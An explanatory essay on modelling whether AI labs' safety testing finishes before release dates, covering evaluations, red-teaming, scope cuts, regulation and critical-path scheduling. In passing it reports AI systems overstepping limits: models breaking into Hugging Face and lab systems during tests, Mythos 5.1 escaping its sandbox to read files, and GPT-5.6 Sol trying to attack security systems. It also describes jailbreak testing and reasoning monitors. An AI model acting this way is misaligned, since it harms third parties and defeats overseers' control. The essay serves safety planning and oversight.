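# Modeling Whether Safety Work at AI Labs Will Finish Before Release Deadlines

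## The work before a release and the dates it must meet

Before an AI lab (a company that develops large AI models) releases a new model, its staff and outside partners do safety work. They test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, look for ways around its safeguards, fix what fails and write up the results. Much of this work needs a complete or nearly complete model, and by the time one exists, the lab has often chosen a release date. People who plan the work or judge the plan from outside want to know the on-time probability, which is the probability that the lab will meet all its finish criteria by that date. The finish criteria are a written list of the results that must exist before the safety work counts as done.

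Project scheduling offers methods for estimating the probability that safety work will finish before a release. These methods require a description of the work and a deadline, and at AI labs both tend to change.

### From training to the launch decision

Most of the models in question are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A lab first trains such a model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to act as an assistant. Engineers save versions called checkpoints along the way, and safety testing starts on these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes the lab's usual routine. Evaluators test several checkpoints during training, and the company bases its final judgement of risk on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The release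 candidate is the version the lab intends to release, which engineers hold fixed for testing.

Early testing saves time, but its results are less certain because the model keeps changing after the test. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff for part of its work on Mythos 5.1. The experts who probed the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier checkpoint that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would have hidden some of that knowledge. Anthropic considered that checkpoint representative, and it ran the automated tests for its higher biological threshold on the final version. A planner can therefore schedule some tasks before the release candidate exists, as long as someone also has time to check whether the early results still hold.

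An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI ran its model Astra on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so they built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. A schedule that listed only "run ExploitBench" would have left out the work of building that second version. OpenAI also tested Astra's tendencies by giving it the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and watching whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Astra never tried to, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 56% of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards.

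Red-teaming means deliberate attempts by people or programs to make a model or its safeguards fail. In Anthropic's expert panel, specialists tried to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, so the result can depend a good deal on who is available to take part. OpenAI also uses programs as attackers. In one test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts its strategy, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. That standard gets harder quickly as *n* grows. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). More time for red-teaming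 therefore tends to lead to more repairs, which also take time.

The repairs are mitigations, changes that lower a risk, such as further training, a misuse filter or restricted access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, it added a filter that sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A mitigation also creates a second round of testing. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs must test a model before its safety measures are in place, to learn how dangerous it could be, and again afterwards, to learn whether the measures work. For Astra, OpenAI also reran the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that testers had found in earlier periods, in case an old weakness had returned.

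Lab employees do most of this work. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. OpenAI has separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the head of safety, according to a company statement in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI issued the statement to dispute that it had disbanded the team that used to hold these duties. Government institutes and nonprofits also take part. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could control what it reveals in its written reasoning, which matters because OpenAI monitors that reasoning for signs of misconduct. The nonprofit METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It takes no payment for this work, but labs give it model access and free usage, according to METR's *Our current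 approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

Outside testers depend on the lab for an access window, the time they have to use the model before its release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found arrangements ranging from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A longer window lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, then debug and rerun them. It also takes up lab staff's time and, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, could interfere with the release schedule.

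The lab then publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic publishes a card with each release, and the one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, so the writing has to keep pace with the last tests. Some errors still reach the published card. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 it corrected the card's scores on a set of health evaluations, which staff had run with the wrong configuration.

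Named people decide whether to launch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions, and that officer and the chief executive together decide whether the company's periodic risk assessments are adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight. Besides endorsing or opposing a launch, the advisory group can request further evaluation or stronger protections, and such a request would come when the schedule has the least time left for it.

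### Where release dates come from

A rival's launch can set the date of a release. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, and about two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other projects (Fortune, 2025). The Verge, in a report reproduced by the site techyes, said that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to December 9 under pressure from competitors. The model came out on December 11. OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told reporters that the release was not a direct response to Gemini 3, according to Fortune. The cause remains uncertain because The Verge relied on unnamed sources and Simo had an interest in denying haste. Neither account shows whether the safety work for GPT-5.2 had to change.

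Other dates come from a company's own commitments. It may want a new model to show at a developer conference that it announced months ahead, or it may have agreed in a contract to give a customer some capability by the end of a quarter. A lab may also plan releases at regular intervals. Intervals can be short. For example, GPT-5.2 appeared less than a month after GPT-5.1. If the safety work takes longer than the interval, work on one model overlaps with work on the next, and the same specialists have to handle both at once.

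Some of these dates are harder to move than others. A lab cannot move a hard date without serious consequences, such as a contractual penalty or having nothing to present at a conference. A target is a date the lab intends to meet but can revise. OpenAI's dates look mostly like targets. The Verge's reporter noted that they often shift with development problems, server capacity and rivals' announcements. In August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. The company slowed the model's development and left the release date open, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

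Whether the release date is hard or only a target changes what an estimate means. The probability of finishing on time is P(*T* ≤ *D*), where *T* is the day the lab meets its last finish criterion and *D* is the release date. If the date is hard, *D* is known and only *T* is uncertain, but if it is a target, *D* can move too. A rival's launch may pull *D* forward and lower the probability even though the work hasn't changed. And if a lab postpones every release until the safety work is complete, *T* ≤ *D* will hold for all its past releases. That record is evidence of caution, but it doesn't help predict whether the lab will keep the date now on the calendar. A forecast should therefore specify the release date it uses and the day on which that date was current.

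### First use inside the lab

A model is usually in use before its public release. Lab employees may already have it writing code and helping with research, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls internal deployment. The gap between internal use and public release can be long. According to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic had voluntarily kept its model Claude Mythos from the general public for four months and was still doing so when the essay was written.

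Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that this makes public release the wrong deadline. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions. If it can also run code and reach a network, it can do damage as soon as engineers switch it on, so a test finished just before public launch comes too late to prevent that damage.

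Events in the summer of 2026 support him. During a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents at OpenAI also breached the lab's internal systems, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In a smaller case described in Anthropic's system card, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the severity as low. These models all reached off-limits systems or files without needing a public release.

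The argument applies to some harms more than others. A stranger who wants help with a weapon generally has to wait until the model is available, unless someone steals it first, so the filters against misuse can still be due by the public release. Tests of whether the model stays within its permissions have to be done earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. But testing is itself a use of the model, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so the sandbox and the monitoring have to be ready before the evaluations begin.

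OpenAI has since moved some of its deadlines earlier. Its framework already required safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" capability level, regardless of release plans. For Astra, it added alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most employees could use the model as a coding agent. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many tasks involving Astra, including some evaluations, stopped until engineers had moved them to the more secure environment. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, but that work still had to wait for the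 new infrastructure.

Anthropic's policy also sets a weaker requirement for internal use. Once the company determines that a model it uses internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It can keep using the model during that time, so this requirement sets a deadline for disclosure but not for finishing the tests.

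*Beware delaying public deployment* raises the tentative concern that delaying a model's public release widens the gap between the AI that labs use and the AI that everyone else can examine. This concern counts for less where the main danger is misuse by customers, but it fits Hobbhahn's point, since a later launch gives no protection against what a model does inside the lab in the meantime. An estimate for a capable model needs at least two dates, one for first internal use and one for public release, each with its own list of work.

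### Meeting a date by doing less

A lab can meet a release date by finishing the planned work or by making a scope cut, which means dropping, shrinking or waiving some of that work. Astra's release shows how little one can tell about this from the release date alone. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra when it acts as an agent, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI published those limitations in the system card and released the model the same day. Whether the safety work was finished on September 3 depends on whether the missing tests were ever a condition of release. This question is likely to come up often, because some testers have told Axios that they now get days where they once had weeks.

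A lab can also have good reasons to skip safety work. Anthropic sometimes skips its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the state of the art, because it expects the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. An outsider who sees only that a study is missing cannot tell whether the lab skipped it for this reason or because of deadline pressure.

The estimate can mislead because *T* may depend on *D*. If a team can shorten its list as the date approaches, the work will nearly always end on time. A forecaster who learns from past launches will then arrive at a probability close to 100%, from which readers can learn almost nothing about how much testing took place. The probability is informative only if someone wrote the list down before the pressure began and recorded every later change to it.

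## Deciding what counts as finished

An on-time probability refers to a specific list of finish criteria. If *C* is the list, *T*(*C*) is the day the lab meets the last item on it, and *D* is the release deadline, the quantity to estimate is P(*T*(*C*) ≤ *D*). If a manager removes an item and changes nothing else, the work cannot finish later, so the probability stays the same or rises. Two people using different lists can give 40% and 95% for the same launch and both be right. A forecaster therefore needs a numbered, dated version of the list, fixed before results start to come in, and should cite that version with the estimate.

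### Date, scope and thoroughness

A team that has fallen behind can move the release date, test fewer things, or test each thing less thoroughly. Extra staff and computing power sometimes help, but few people can judge whether a model's advice on biological weapons would work, and a lab is unlikely to find more of these experts in a week.

Anthropic's public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) reports in its October 2024 entry that the latest round of tests finished three days late. The policy then required a round every three months. The company wrote that the extra days had improved its elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, but some evaluations still lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample several answers and keep the best. Leaving out such techniques can make a model look weaker than it is, though Anthropic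 considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anyone could have checked the delay against the interval in the policy, but the missing techniques were much harder to see from outside. Readers know about them because Anthropic reviewed its own work and published the shortfall.

Most scope cuts leave the task list looking complete. The simplest is to do fewer runs or spend fewer hours. Suppose red-teamers would find a working jailbreak about once every 200 hours of effort, at random and at a steady rate. The chance that they find none in *h* hours is *e* to the power of −*h*/200. The same model would pass a 400-hour exercise about 14% of the time and a 40-hour exercise about 82% of the time. Cutting the hours therefore shortens the schedule in two ways, because the test ends sooner and is less likely to find anything that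 needs repair.

A lab can also test an earlier checkpoint instead of the release candidate. This is sometimes reasonable, as with the checkpoint that Anthropic gave its biology and chemistry experts, but it cuts the planned work if the plan called for testing the final version and nobody checks that the result holds for that version. The lab can also run the test and waive a failure. A waiver removes both the repair and the retest from the schedule, so it can greatly raise the probability of finishing on time. Finally, the lab can launch first and publish the report later. This delays outside scrutiny even when staff have finished every test, and it can also hide unfinished tests.

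### Writing a criterion that someone can judge

"Red-teaming complete" is a poor finish criterion because almost any amount of red-teaming satisfies it. A usable version might read as follows, with invented dates and numbers:

> By October 9, at least four testers, two of them from outside the company, spend a total of 400 hours trying to get help with biological weapons from release candidate 3, with its launch filters switched on. The candidate passes if no single method of attack gets full answers to more than 2 of the 10 agreed questions. The head of safeguards signs the result. Any later change to the model or the filters voids the result, unless the head of safeguards records why it still holds. The criterion is unmet if nobody has run the test or if nobody has signed the result.

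The criterion needs both the hours and the pass mark. Without required hours, a team that barely looked would find nothing and pass. The pass mark is needed because the work would otherwise count as finished however badly the model did. The hours also determine how strong the evidence from a pass is. If testers find no successful method in 400 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 130 hours (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of hours). A lab that needs stronger evidence has to plan more hours before the exercise starts.

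The version number prevents anyone from quietly substituting an earlier checkpoint, and the clause on later changes covers a model that engineers retrain after it has passed. The last sentence defines how to count missing work. Without it, a summary can omit tests that never ran and show only that every completed test passed.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal that partly defines what counts as finished. In February 2026, the company set a target date of January 1, 2027 for building an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal specified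 a date, a subject and a standard of comparison, but its pass mark was less clear. The internal findings were to be judged in a report on whether they were "more substantial in aggregate", and people could disagree about whether one broad jailbreak outweighs ten narrow ones. The goal also did not name who would decide.

### What the law supplies

European rules come closest to a ready-made list. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet those duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

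The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lets each signatory set its own criteria for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, but requires it to write them down. For four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may put a model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding mitigations, then assess the model again.

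Appendix 3.4 of the chapter requires that evaluators, including independent ones, have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a strict minimum. The time should also suit the novelty of the method, so a lab could defend a shorter period for a test it has run many times. The appendix does not require all 20 days to come after the release candidate exists, so evaluators could design and debug their tests on an earlier checkpoint. A planner who wants 20 days on the release candidate has to freeze that version at least four weeks before launch, and earlier to leave room for repairs. After a repair the company must reassess the risks, but it can keep the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold, so the 20 days do not automatically start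 again.

The chapter requires a signatory to complete a full assessment before it puts the model on the market. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by that day, though it may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case it must immediately send an interim report with its justification for going ahead and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it can leave the detailed evaluation results for the full report. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees those results. A finish list for a European release should have separate items for the assessment and the report, because only the report may be late.

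The chapter also lets a company skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The Model Report has to explain how the model meets these conditions, so a lab can show that it skipped a study for a good reason.

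California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no passing standard or minimum testing time. Developers have 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their framework, so a lab could loosen a criterion, release a model under the looser version and justify the change afterwards. A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This penalty makes clear public criteria more useful to outsiders, but it also gives companies a reason to publish criteria that nobody could prove they had missed.

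The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027. Even the original ban would have left planners to work out which tests could show that a risk was reasonable.

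### What the labs have promised

Because the laws rely so heavily on companies' own frameworks, most of a finish list has to come from the labs. Their promises have become more conditional over time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

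Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). This version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that a given harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

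Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model (one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of risk reduction and delay until it does. The policy includes no similar promise for when competitors are close behind with weak safeguards, although Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which case applies.

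OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document that applies parts of this approach to California's law and the EU code, but described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

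Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" as thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. Under the September 2025 version, before launching a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

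Clauses about rivals complicate a forecast because one event can change both the release date and the list of required safety work. A competitor's launch may lead executives to release sooner, which lowers the probability of finishing on time. If the competitor's safeguards are weak, the launch may also let the lab drop a requirement, which raises that probability. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the estimate at, say, 70% while the amount of safety work shrinks. A forecaster can catch this by writing the rival's behaviour into the list as a condition ("if no competitor has released a comparable model, the following tests also apply") and estimating each case separately.

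None of these frameworks lists exactly what must be done before the safety work counts as finished. Someone inside the lab still has to turn phrases like "a strong argument" or "sufficiently minimize" into named tests, each with a number of hours and a pass mark, and outsiders will rarely see the result.

### Changing the list

A frozen list can go out of date. Anthropic made this argument in 2024, when it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance. It wrote that predefined tests may miss new risks or may trigger well before a model is actually dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI had the same problem when Astra got a perfect score on a hacking benchmark, and staff set out to build a harder version. A lab that kept to its original list would have learned little from that score.

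Criteria can also become too weak as they age. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before models approached their present abilities in biology or hacking. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face and Astra had come near the critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. The monitor checks every token (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. From August 7, less than four weeks before Astra's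 release, it also covered all of Astra's work with tools. A forecast made in July against a frozen list of criteria would have left this work out, and it would have been wrong to hold OpenAI to that list.

A test can remain in place after it stops giving a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The report gives readers more to examine than a verdict alone, but a planner can more easily predict when a report will be written than whether its argument will persuade anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier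 AI training* similarly proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues, though OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this.

These cases justify letting criteria change, but not letting a team change them alone in the last week before a launch, when a test that has gone stale and a test that the model is about to fail can look much the same. A lab can guard against this by recording each change and the reason for it, and by requiring approval from someone who is not responsible for the release date. The EU chapter already requires a version number, a date and an explanation for every update to a company's framework. It also describes a senior risk officer who must not be responsible for research or product development, though it does not give that officer a veto over changes to the criteria.

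The labs only partly separate the people who approve changes to the criteria for finished work from the people who answer for the launch date. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints board members. When a Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger, both the board and the trust must approve it. But Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each release, and the board does not vote when an evaluator swaps one benchmark for another. The Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such small changes, as long as somebody else answers for the launch date. At OpenAI, the internal safety group advises company leaders, who make the final decision and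 also have commercial reasons to care about the date.

The approval rule can be lighter for changes that add work. A tester who finds a new kind of attack should be able to add it to the list the same day, while a proposal to lower a pass mark or drop a test should wait for a signature. Anthropic has adopted a related principle for its safety roadmap, saying it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot meet that goal.

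A forecaster can then report two probabilities, that the team will finish the original list by the deadline and that it will finish the current one. Suppose both start at 60%, and a month later the probability is 85% for the current list but 45% for the original. The team has fallen behind on its original plan, and the apparent improvement comes from changes to the list. The change log shows whether the team replaced stale tests with better ones or just removed work.

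## Mapping the tasks and what depends on what

Finish criteria specify the results a lab needs but not the order of the work. Red-teamers cannot attack a release candidate until it exists, and nobody can review a report until it is written. To find out whether a date is possible, a planner turns the criteria into tasks, estimates how many days each will take, and records which tasks have to wait for others. The critical path method then gives the earliest day all the work could end and identifies the tasks that would push that day back if they ran late.

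### Calculating the earliest finish

The table shows a small release with invented figures, all in working days, and the plan starts on day 1. The method unrealistically treats each duration as certain, but estimating probabilities requires the same map of dependencies.

| | Task | Days | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
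| A | Finish training and freeze the release candidate | 10 | – | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| B | Build a harder hacking test | 12 | – | 1 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| C | Arrange access for outside testers | 8 | – | 1 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| D | Run automated evaluations | 5 | A, B | 13 | 17 | 16 | 20 | 3 |
| E | Expert red-teaming | 8 | A | 11 | 18 | 13 | 20 | 2 |
| F | Outside testing | 10 | A, C | 11 | 20 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
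| G | Write the report | 4 | D, E, F | 21 | 24 | 21 | 24 | 0 |
| H | Review and decide | 3 | G | 25 | 27 | 25 | 27 | 0 |

The arithmetic follows GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), a manual from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The forward pass works from the first tasks to the last and fills in the earliest dates:

earliest finish = earliest start + duration − 1

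The formula subtracts 1 because the starting day counts as a day of work. A task that depends on several others starts the day after the last of them ends. The automated evaluations require both the release candidate, ready on day 10, and the new hacking test, ready on day 12, so they run from day 13 to day 17. The report can't start until outside testing ends on day 20, so the review ends on day 27.

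The backward pass starts from day 27 and works back to the first tasks, to find how late each one could end without moving the launch:

latest start = latest finish − duration + 1

A task has to end before the latest start of every task that depends on it. Three kinds of testing depend on the release candidate, and their latest starts are days 16, 13 and 11. Engineers therefore have to freeze the candidate by day 10 so that outside testing can start on day 11.

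A task's float is its latest start minus its earliest start. Expert red-teaming can slip by two days without delaying the launch, but outside testing cannot slip at all. Finishing the candidate, outside testing, the report and the review have no float, so they form the critical path, which takes 27 days (10 + 10 + 4 + 3). Speeding up the automated evaluations would not bring the launch forward. Cutting outside testing from ten days to five would bring it forward by only two days, because the report would then have to wait for the red-teaming.

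Tasks in a chain share their float. If staff take three extra days to build the hacking test, the automated evaluations have no float left. The float calculation is also only correct if the planner recorded every dependency. If the planner forgot that outside testers need access before they can start, the calculation would give the access paperwork 19 days of float instead of two. A manager could then put off the paperwork for weeks and delay the launch.

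### Late candidates and late repairs

Tests of the final version have to wait for training to end, so when training runs over and the launch date stays the same, the extra days come out of testing. Suppose training takes 15 days instead of ten. Testing still has to end by day 20 to allow time for the report and the review, so only five days remain for it. The automated evaluations just fit, but expert red-teaming needs eight days and outside testing needs ten. Outside testing now has a float of −5 days, and a negative float means the plan cannot meet its date.

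A repair can also invalidate earlier test results. Suppose outside testers report a serious jailbreak on day 20 and engineers need four days to fix it. The review ends on day 31 if the lab retests nothing, day 36 if it reruns the automated evaluations, and day 41 if it repeats all the tests. The lab's decision about which earlier results still hold can therefore affect the schedule more than the repair time does.

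That decision depends on what the engineers changed. A new filter in front of the model does not change what the model knows, so old results about its knowledge should hold, but staff have to retest the safeguards. Further training changes the model itself and could affect any result. The critical path method does not allow an arrow back to an earlier task, so the planner has to add each repair and retest as a new task.

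### Preparation that has to start early

Outside testers may need accounts for more than one version of a model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic engaged testers to examine versions trained against harmful behavior, versions without that training, or both. Some work also requires restricted information. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that such restrictions had limited its understanding of who might build biological weapons and what abilities they would need. A tester without a security clearance cannot make up for this by working longer, and a lab is unlikely to get someone cleared within a 27-day plan.

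Trials with human participants also take a long time to prepare. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts then graded the plans. The 16 hours are a small part of such a project, since someone also has to write the task and recruit the participants and graders. But some of this work does not depend on the new model. Another test compared the model's RNA designs with those of 57 people, and a lab can collect human results like these before training ends.

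Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that their results no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of the company's hacking evaluations, including the benchmark Cybench, where it scored about 100% with 30 attempts at each task. The company needed harder tests to keep tracking progress.

Building a harder test can take a lot of work. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company told him that its model could simply find new flaws on the open internet.

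In the example, building the hacking test has three days of float only because someone knew on day 1 that the lab would need it. If staff didn't learn that the old test was saturated until its scores came in on day 17, they would finish building the new one on day 29 and running it on day 34, and the launch would slip by 14 days.

A changed test also makes old scores harder to compare. On the old version of a virology test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, but it could compare the two versions only because it had results for the same models on both. A planner who replaces a test should add time to rerun older models on the new one.

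### Shared staff, computers and connections

The table assumes that tasks can run at the same time unless one depends on another. This is true only if each task has its own people and equipment. GAO warns that a schedule that leaves out resources implies an unlimited supply of them.

Float can sometimes solve the problem. In one of GAO's examples, a plan for building a house has its two owners doing 40 hours of work in one day to choose subcontractors. Spreading that work over two weeks does not delay the house, because the owners are waiting for a building permit anyway. Planners use the term resource leveling for moving tasks or reassigning work until the people available can do it all.

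Leveling delays the finish date when there is too little float. Suppose one team has to do both the expert red-teaming and the automated evaluations. It has 13 days of work and cannot start before day 11, so it finishes on day 23 at the earliest. The launch then moves from day 27 to day 30, even though neither task was on the original critical path. If the team instead waits for the new hacking test and runs the automated evaluations before the red-teaming, the launch moves to day 32.

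US border officials planned one of a set of surveillance programs in Arizona as if its staff would work on nothing else, but the programs shared people, including contracting officers. GAO found that the sharing had contributed to delays, and that officials had put off two planning documents for one program because two others had priority. At an AI lab, a schedule for a single model would likewise leave out any overlapping work on the next release, so the planner needs a calendar for each scarce specialist that covers all the models.

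Tests that don't depend on each other can still delay each other if they share computing power. To get a stable score on a benchmark of command-line tasks, Anthropic ran 89 tasks 15 times each on Opus 4.6, in three batches at different times. Running all 1,335 trials on each of four checkpoints would bring the total to 5,340, and other evaluations may need the same machines.

Outside testers often have to share a single connection to the model with a usage limit, according to Axios. They soon reach the limit and cannot run large or thorough evaluations in the time they have. Suppose two groups test during the same ten days, and each needs the connection's full capacity for seven of them. Each group's plan looks feasible on its own, but together they need 14 days, so either the launch slips by four days or somebody cuts the tests. A planner can find the conflict by adding up the expected use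 before the access window opens, and a lab can often solve it by raising the limit.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6

The last row of the table, "Review and decide", can stand for a long chain of work. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic described several steps:

1. Teams for biology, cybersecurity and "Takeoff Intel", a newly formed group, tested the model and summarized their findings in a report.
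2. The Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticized the report independently.
3. The report and the criticism went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive.
4. The company consulted outside experts about the final results.
5. Takeoff Intel issued a final report, and the stress-testing team commented on it.
6. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which level of safeguards the model required.

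Most of these steps have to wait for an earlier one. Reviewers can save time by reading drafts, but a serious objection to the final report would come when the schedule had almost no float left. If the team then had to go back to testing, the lab would have to delay the launch or proceed without an answer to the objection.

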